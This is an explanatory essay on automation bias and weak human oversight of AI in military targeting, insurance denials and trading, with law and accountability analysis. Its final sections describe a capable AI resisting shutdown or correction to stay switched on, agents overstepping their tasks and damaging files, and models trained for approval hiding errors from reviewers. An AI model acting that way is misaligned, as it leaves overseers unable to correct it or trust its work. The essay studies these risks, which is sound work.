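Warnings about AI error help somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify images of tissue with an AI whose suggestions were wrong in 10 of 60 cases. Students who had read that 20% of its suggestions were wrong followed fewer of them in the second half of the task than students who had not. The uninformed students later estimated the error rate at 22%, close to the actual 17%, so they had noticed that the AI made mistakes and still followed it.

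Vicente and Matute conclude that telling people an AI is "20% wrong" works better than telling them it is "80% correct", but the difference between the groups given each wording was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, participants who were warned and then helped by the AI still made more errors than those who worked alone. This was a harsh test because the task was easy and the AI was biased, but it shows that a warning doesn't undo the effect of bad advice.

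Training seems to have similar limits. Green cites research showing that training reduces some kinds of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Hay wants the US Army to test soldiers with AI in its most realistic exercises, including when they are sleep-deprived, because civilian studies can't reproduce the strain of combat.

A more specific warning may do better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians already trained in AI. They assessed six written cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could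 be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Unlike a general warning, the light shows reviewers which cases to check most closely, but it would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

Explanations can improve results without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

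Explanations seem to help most when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task from scratch, as five studies cited by *AI Watchdog* found. The results of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this. When people looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, full explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than partial ones did. A reader can check a spelling correction at a glance, but an explanation of why a man resembles a militant doesn't give the reviewer a quick way to find out whether he is one.

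Some tools mainly save time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking requests for a court to rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used it were 6% more accurate and over 25% faster, but the test included too few defective requests to tell whether they rejected more of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. If managers use the time saved to give each reviewer more cases, the benefit could disappear.

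### Second reviewers and planted errors

If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, only a quarter get through, but if both read the same misleading file, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. Colleagues may also talk less when a machine gives them an answer. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed more wrong prompts and discussed their decisions less than crews with paper checklists.

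In breast screening, two readers often examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared human second readers who followed an AI with those who followed another person. The odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because its threshold produced more false alarms, which left the second readers more errors to catch.

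An organization can't use ordinary cases to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, because it doesn't know about the errors they missed. It can estimate that share by planting known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert, since people tend to miss rare errors. In targeting, a separate lock would have to prevent anyone from carrying out a strike on a planted case.

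*Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers do, because they may be easier to spot than real ones. An officer who catches an obviously wrong address, for instance, might still miss that a fighter had given his phone to his brother. The study tested AI reviewers, not people. It also gives a rule for anyone who wants to skip review altogether. To support a claim that the error rate is below some level, they need to check a random sample and find no errors, and the sample size needed is 3 divided by that level. A claim of less than 1% needs 300 clean cases, and a claim of less than 0.1% needs 3,000.

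### Controls that don't depend on attention

An organization can also reduce harm with hard limits, which don't rely on someone noticing each mistake. They work well when a number or a simple fact marks the danger, as with pre-trade limits on large orders. An insurer could program its system to continue payment while a doctor's order to keep weight off a leg was in force, which would have protected Dolores Millam during her first six weeks. But hard limits can't be used to identify a civilian who is listed as a fighter in the data.

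A cap on the number of cases protects the time that reviewers need. With ten reviewers and 40 minutes per case, the organization in the example could act on at most 100 cases a day. An army would not attack a target that nobody had time to check, and an insurer would pay for care that nobody had time to review. Some fighters would escape as a result, and insurers would pay for some unnecessary treatment. But commanders and managers would have to accept these losses openly, instead of rushing the checks and shifting the harm to the people on the list.

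Random audits of approved cases show whether the other controls are working. If 3.2% of approvals are wrong, an audit of 300 should find about ten mistakes. At 40 minutes per case, the audit takes one person 30 working days, which is little work for an organization that approves nearly 1,000 cases a day. The auditors need evidence from outside the system, and someone must have the power to suspend the software if the results are bad.

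In insurance, an independent reviewer could check every denial automatically, so that a patient's care no longer depended on whether the family could manage an appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. At half an hour each, checking them all would take about 1,400 full-time reviewers working 220 days a year. That is a lot of people, but reasonable for a programme with tens of millions of members. For nursing home stays, reviewers would have to check the denial before payment stopped. They would need the same five conditions as any other human approver, and they would soon be overloaded if denials rose but the number of reviewers did not.

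Investigating strikes afterwards can't help the people already killed, but it can check things that someone approving a name can't see, including whether the target was still at home. It works best on a random sample of strikes, because complaints come mainly from survivors who are able to contact investigators. Investigators who can't reach the site may have to rely on video, phone data and hospital records. If they found that 15 of 100 randomly chosen strikes had killed the wrong person, the rate across all strikes would probably be between 9% and 23%. Commanders could then raise the threshold or require a second source before approving the next list.

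## What does the law require of the human who approves, and who answers for the harm?

The law holds people and organizations responsible for what they do with software, but it rarely specifies how carefully they must check the output. Trading firms have paid heavily for their software's mistakes. Insurers have mostly had to pay only for care they were already obliged to cover, and no army is publicly known to have punished an officer for relying on targeting software.

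### What the law of war demands of a commander

The law of war applies to a strike in the same way whether a person or a program suggested the target. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions by doing whatever is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that deciding whether to attack therefore involves more than identifying a target.

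The rule of distinction is hard to apply to software that scores people. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains these rules, requires attackers to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't set a percentage for how much doubt is allowed, so a commander can't tell from the treaty whether a 10% chance of error is too much. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the treaty, although both accept many of its rules as binding.

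Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into stages, using Lavender and Where's Daddy? as examples. An army first decides who counts as a lawful target, then whether a particular person fits that description, and then where that person is. Reported mistakes in Gaza occurred at all three stages: a definition of Hamas membership that included civil servants, a wrong score, and a phone that someone else was carrying. A check at one stage does little about mistakes at another. For instance, confirming that a phone is at home can't show whether its owner is a fighter.

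Proportionality depends on an estimate of civilian deaths, so a commander who gets that estimate from software needs to know how wrong it could be.

Lyngaas reports that the law puts no explicit limits on where armies may use AI in targeting, beyond making commanders responsible. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that an inquiry into a strike like the one in Minab would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That standard rightly protects an officer who had good grounds for trusting a report that turned out to be wrong. It should be harder to meet for someone who didn't know how old the report was.

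*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* gives a more detailed standard. It interprets "appropriate care", a phrase from an international declaration on military AI, as requiring conscious decisions that take account of what a system does, the user's training on it, and the target and its surroundings. The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records would not have met this standard, because they misunderstood what the system did.

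The word "feasible" also leaves room for argument. A soldier under fire has little time to verify a target, but planners who choose to hit 1,000 sites on the first day of a war create their own shortage of time. It would be odd if that shortage excused them from checking, yet the law has no clear rule on how far a commander's chosen pace can excuse weaker checks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has published the argument that decision-support software can help armies obey that law by analysing more information, faster. It has also published a warning from Zhou (2024), one of its legal advisers, that the way these systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgement at all.

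### Does the US rule on human judgement cover targeting software?

The main US policy on this subject is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The phrase has been central to the US position in international talks, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon kept the wording unchanged when it revised the directive that year.

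The directive probably doesn't cover most decision-support software. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that lists targets on a map doesn't fire anything. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons with software that identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks the ones selected. The directive could therefore cover a function when it is built into a missile launcher but not when it runs on an analyst's computer.

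The directive requires a display that makes clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. If that requirement had applied to Maven, the Pentagon would have had to address the misunderstanding that officials described after the Minab strike. Even if the directive did apply, though, Maven would not have needed the approval that three senior officials must give for many autonomous weapons, because semi-autonomous systems are exempt from that approval.

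CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. That would close part of the gap but leave open the part most relevant here, because a person formally approved the targets in Gaza and Iran. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

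President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete the update and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but press coverage of a congressional hearing that month still cited the 2023 text.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 does cover decision support. NDTV reports that it directs forces to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. It also discusses the possibility of completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon has not released the doctrine to the public.

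Congress may add its own rule. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The rule would cover targeting software, which the directive may not. But the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would involve, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name could still argue that this was appropriate. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes another provision, meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. Negotiators were still working on a final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared.

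### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

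Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to procedure, and that some observers want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks could move faster, but the states that develop the most advanced weapons might stay away.

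The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, pointing to an October UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

Even a strong treaty might not cover Gospel, Lavender and Maven. The treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and people approved the targets that these three programs produced. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) argues that the focus on autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from uses of AI that may be more influential. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, describes research suggesting that decision-support software is likely to face less scrutiny and fewer obstacles to deployment than autonomous weapons. An army that wants AI to speed up its attacks therefore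 has a legal reason to keep a person approving the targets, however little that person does.

### When every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another Israeli law professor, argue that software could also greatly increase the number of deaths without anyone breaking the law. The law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find or attack every target. Decision-support software removes much of that last limit, so an army can come closer to carrying out as many attacks as the law allows.

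The proportionality rule doesn't limit total civilian deaths, because commanders apply it to each attack separately. In Shereshevsky's illustration, analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and software finds 18,250. Suppose the army attacks them all, and each strike is expected to kill one civilian and is important enough to justify that death. Expected civilian deaths then rise from 100 a year to 18,250, although every strike is lawful.

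Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow civilian harm only when the target is of high value. Either rule would have barred many of the reported strikes on junior suspects at home in Gaza. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. Officers may also treat a fixed threshold as a number of civilians they are allowed to kill, a risk evident in the Gaza testimony.

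Shereshevsky admits a gap in the evidence for this argument, since an army without the software might destroy just as much in a bitter urban war by attacking whatever it could find. Israel struck more than 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2008–09 and 2012, before it had Gospel. The software probably matters most for targets that are hard to find by other means, such as thousands of low-ranking members.

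### Who checks after a strike?

Rules on precautions and proportionality have little effect if nobody investigates the results. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, track and respond to civilian harm, and in May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published a review of how well the Pentagon had carried it out. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found progress until early 2025, including a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Senior officials then proposed major changes, on which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not announce a decision. Even so, staff left or moved to other jobs, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Pentagon stopped paying for the database that tracked civilian harm.

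The database could have helped verify reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. On the day the review came out, the US commander in the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate such reports, according to The Intercept (2026). A former head of harm assessments at the center called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the center. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right now" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). Just Security, a legal analysis site, reads the review the same way. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers complained to Hegseth about the cuts. The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth had also fired the military's top lawyers, who advise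 leaders on the law of armed conflict. The military says it takes the problem seriously, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revised targeting doctrine puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm.

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. The commission opened with a case from Iraq in 2004, when a US squad leader met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold their fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

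Several witnesses wanted better records. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties identify incidents involving AI, which the law doesn't currently require. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to check whether AI-assisted strikes hit the intended targets. Joseph Chapa, a former officer, warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex AI system produced a recommendation. An army could still record what the approving officer saw, how long the file was open and what evidence it contained, which would resolve many of the questions about Gaza and Minab.

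### What an insurer's doctor must do

Health insurers face more specific rules. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

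In February 2024, CMS explained how this applied to algorithms. An insurer may use one to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition and find that the patient no longer qualifies. It also may not rely on other patients' data in place of the patient's own records.

If an insurer today stopped paying for a patient's care on the 17th day, as Frances Walter's insurer did, whether the decision was lawful would depend on the reason. It would comply if a doctor had read the patient's notes and correctly concluded that she no longer needed the care, even if the software had predicted the same day. To prove a breach, a regulator would need evidence of what the doctor read and why they agreed. A target for matching the software's predictions would be useful evidence, but the guidance does not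 forbid such targets.

CMS can fine an insurer that breaks its rules or stop it from enrolling new members. So far, there appears to be no public penalty specifically for relying on an algorithm to deny care. CMS proposed a further rule on insurers' use of AI in late 2024 but left it out of the regulations it finalized in April 2025.

### State laws and the federal challenge to them

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision. Any software involved must take account of the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on group data.

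Other states have since passed similar laws with important differences:

- Texas forbids the use of an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".
- Maryland also requires insurers to report whether they used AI in denials.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

A rule that only a doctor may deny care would not have stopped the practice ProPublica described at Cigna, where licensed doctors signed the denials in batches. Arizona addresses the problem more directly by requiring individual review, but it sets no minimum time and doesn't list the records a doctor must open. The Texas wording may be the strictest. If a prediction prompts a case manager to prepare a denial, the software has arguably "partly" made that denial, but insurers will presumably reply that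 it only gave information to the person who decided.

These laws also don't protect many of the patients most affected. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so California's rule wouldn't have protected Gene Lokken even if he had lived there. State insurance laws generally don't cover the health plans that large employers fund themselves.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so insurers must obey these laws unless a court or Congress overrides them. State laws on AI in insurance may be harder to override than other state AI laws, because the McCarran-Ferguson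 Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states.

### Europe's rule on automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of this tendency in themselves, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

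These provisions cover skill and authority better than most rules do. They don't set a minimum review time or forbid managers from penalising staff who disagree with the software. Making people aware of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since warnings in experiments reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

The Act would do little about the cases described so far, even if they had all happened in Europe. It excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its high-risk list includes software that sets prices or assesses risk in life and health insurance, and software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for health services. A private insurer's tool for ending payment does not clearly fit either category, and trading algorithms are not on the list.

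The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up with the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organization behind it.

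One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying manually in such conditions. The argument fits even better with a later case, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

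The usual reply is that the organizations are already liable. Commanders answer for the attacks they order, insurers for breaking their contracts, and trading firms for their controls. On this view, a special law for AI would add little, and focusing on the software could distract from the people who set the rules. Feldstein made a similar point at the September hearing, arguing that if commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people set.

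That is correct about who can be liable, but liability has an effect only if someone can prove a breach and bring a case. This is especially hard in war. War crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness, so an officer who honestly believed a wrong score has probably committed no crime. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but that rule doesn't extend to a program, because a program can't commit a crime. Civilians also have little chance of suing, since US and Israeli law block most claims over combat.

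The table compares what has happened in the main cases so far.

| | Paid by the organization | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | No known compensation for Minab; the US military rejected Barakat's claim over the Barisha strike | The inquiry into the 2018 Somalia strike found nobody at fault; the Pentagon has not released its Minab findings |
| Insurance | The care owed to Walter and Millam, and van Terheyden's $350 test | A case manager says NaviHealth fired her, partly for missing its length-of-stay target |
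| Trading | Knight lost over $460 million and paid a $12 million penalty; Citigroup lost $48 million and paid £61.6 million in fines | Sarao received time served and a year of home confinement for spoofing |

The penalties are heaviest in trading, where the software did the least harm to people's lives. Knight and Citigroup immediately lost their own money, and exchanges had a record of every order, so neither firm could deny what had happened. Regulators could fine them without proving what a reviewer was thinking.

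An insurer's mistake, by contrast, can save it money. Suppose it wrongly denies 1,000 requests worth $1,000 each. If patients appeal 11.5% of the denials, as they did across Medicare Advantage in 2024, and win every time, the insurer pays $115,000 and keeps $885,000. Ordering it to pay what it already owed doesn't deter wrongful denials. To do that, a penalty would have to reflect the denials that nobody appealed, which is one reason the proposed class actions matter more than individual rulings.

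Elish's argument only partly fits these cases. It best fits the Detroit detective whom the police department disciplined after a false facial recognition match. In targeting, the officers who approved the names have mostly escaped public blame, as has everyone else involved. The argument fits the case manager's account least, because she says she lost her job partly for keeping patients in care longer than the software predicted. By her account, her employer punished her for departing from the prediction before anyone had shown that it was right.

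## Do these harms tell us anything about more capable AI?

The failures of narrow AI in war, insurance and trading are a useful guide to how organizations will supervise more capable systems. People already approve the actions of general-purpose AI agents too readily, and in one large test they caught only about one dangerous command in seven. But we can learn little from these failures about what software might do if it had aims of its own, which is what many researchers fear most about strong AI.

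### The case for putting present harms first

For at least ten years, critics have argued that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, distracts from the harm AI already does. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called such talk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google to warn that AI might take control from people. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell replied that AI was already spreading discrimination and hate speech. "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she said, according to Fortune (2023).

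Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and gives priority to the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technology can cause. AlgorithmWatch (2025), which campaigns on the effects of automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while today's models need regulating.

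The argument is especially relevant to targeting. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) write that a focus on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has "occluded a much-needed conversation" about the military's present uses of AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety groups cite existential risk and an arms race with China to justify putting AI into military use under weaker safety standards. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a maximum risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people and thought that elected governments, not engineers, should decide what risk was acceptable. Their criticism applies much less to people who see existential risk as a reason to stop building AI than to those who see it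 as a reason to build faster.

### Why strong AI might be a different kind of danger

In an interview with PBS, Hinton acknowledged the present harms of fake news, job losses and bias, then said he wanted to discuss "a different risk", that of superintelligent AI taking control. According to InnovationLeader, he has also said that systems smarter than people "may well develop the goal of taking control". Soares and Yudkowsky likewise say in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that they worry about AI smarter than people, which the leading companies are openly trying to build.

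Some people fear that a strong AI might try to stop anyone from switching it off, which Knight's faulty router did not do. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two claims behind this fear. One is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The other is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. If both are true, a very capable system could resist correction even if its designers gave it a harmless task.

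The possible harm is also far larger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction works out to an average of 400 million deaths. Even a chance of 1 in 100,000 works out to 80,000, more than Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by February 2026.

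But this arithmetic depends on a probability that nobody can check against past cases, because there are none. It also doesn't settle where extra money would do the most good. Regulators know how to keep paying for a patient's nursing home care during an appeal, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe.

### How ordinary failures could add up

Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, "decisive" risk. In "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A small failure spreads through connected systems, feedback makes it larger, and the systems become less able to correct themselves. One of her examples is a trading error that sets off a chain of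 automated responses.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. AI has spread disinformation, eliminated jobs, destabilised markets and weakened trust in government. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments are too divided to restore order.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That supports the claim that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that recovery would be impossible. Similarly, the flash crash of 2010 spread between markets but soon reversed. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to set the threshold at which accumulated damage becomes critical, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against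 her hypothesis. A weaker version, in which ordinary failures accumulate into a catastrophe short of extinction, is easier to believe.

Institutions can also lose the ability to correct mistakes for reasons other than AI. Political leaders cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, although Maven may have made the cuts more dangerous by speeding up targeting.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual harm gets less attention because no single event clearly breaks a rule. Researchers who worry about extinction have still given it some attention. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a slow erosion of human values in his 2002 list of existential risks.

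### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 adults in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits, including how likely and how serious various outcomes would be.

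The headlines about catastrophe made people more likely to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. The main sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and there was no such fall in the larger third experiment.

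*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI. Campaigners against extinction risk may therefore have practical reasons to talk about present harms too.

These studies are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about present harms. They don't show what years of such coverage would do, or how it affects policymakers and funders. A committee with time for one hearing has to choose between the two concerns, even if its members worry about both. Hoes is careful to say only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. A direct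 test would compare research grants, hearings and new rules before and after warnings of extinction became common in 2023.

Officials at the Geneva talks concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected targeting software, which suggests that officials can be distracted. But the talks were not mainly about extinction, so they don't show that warnings of extinction caused this neglect.

Some remedies would help with the risks from both narrow AI and more capable AI. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan propose independent audits and "meaningful human oversight" of critical decisions. Human oversight won't help with either kind of risk if it exists in name only.

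### Do people check general models any better?

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous ones. To measure that, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one request per session. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

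Anthropic was promoting that automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which used an imaginary assistant that handled email, travel and banking. The human-in-the-loop group still approved 40% of the requests in which the assistant overstepped its task (96 of 238).

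Real accidents follow a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

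People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single commands. Many of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that users read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Fewer approvals may therefore mean that people are supervising differently, by monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action.

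Mitchell, who criticised Hinton in 2023, now warns that relying on these agents can make people worse at supervising them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand work to an agent stop practising the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Bainbridge called the same problem an "irony of automation" in 1983. The evidence that it happens with AI agents is still early, but if it does, long use of today's agents could leave people less able to supervise more capable ones.

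### Mistakes a reviewer can't recognise

More capable software should make fewer simple errors, but the errors that remain could be harder to catch, for reasons given in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Training a model to win human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they don't. Models can also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them.

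In the table's hypothetical example, reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of hidden ones. The newer model makes almost no obvious errors but as many hidden ones as the older model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 4 |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 74 | about 6 |
| Errors that get through | 26 | about 18 |
| Share caught | 74% | 23% |

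Fewer errors per case get through with the newer model, even though reviewers catch a much smaller share of its errors. But if the organization used it to process over 41% more cases, more errors would get through in total than before.

An experiment with doctors shows how someone can check an AI's answer and still accept an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions, then showed them a language model's answers and the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model. If they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

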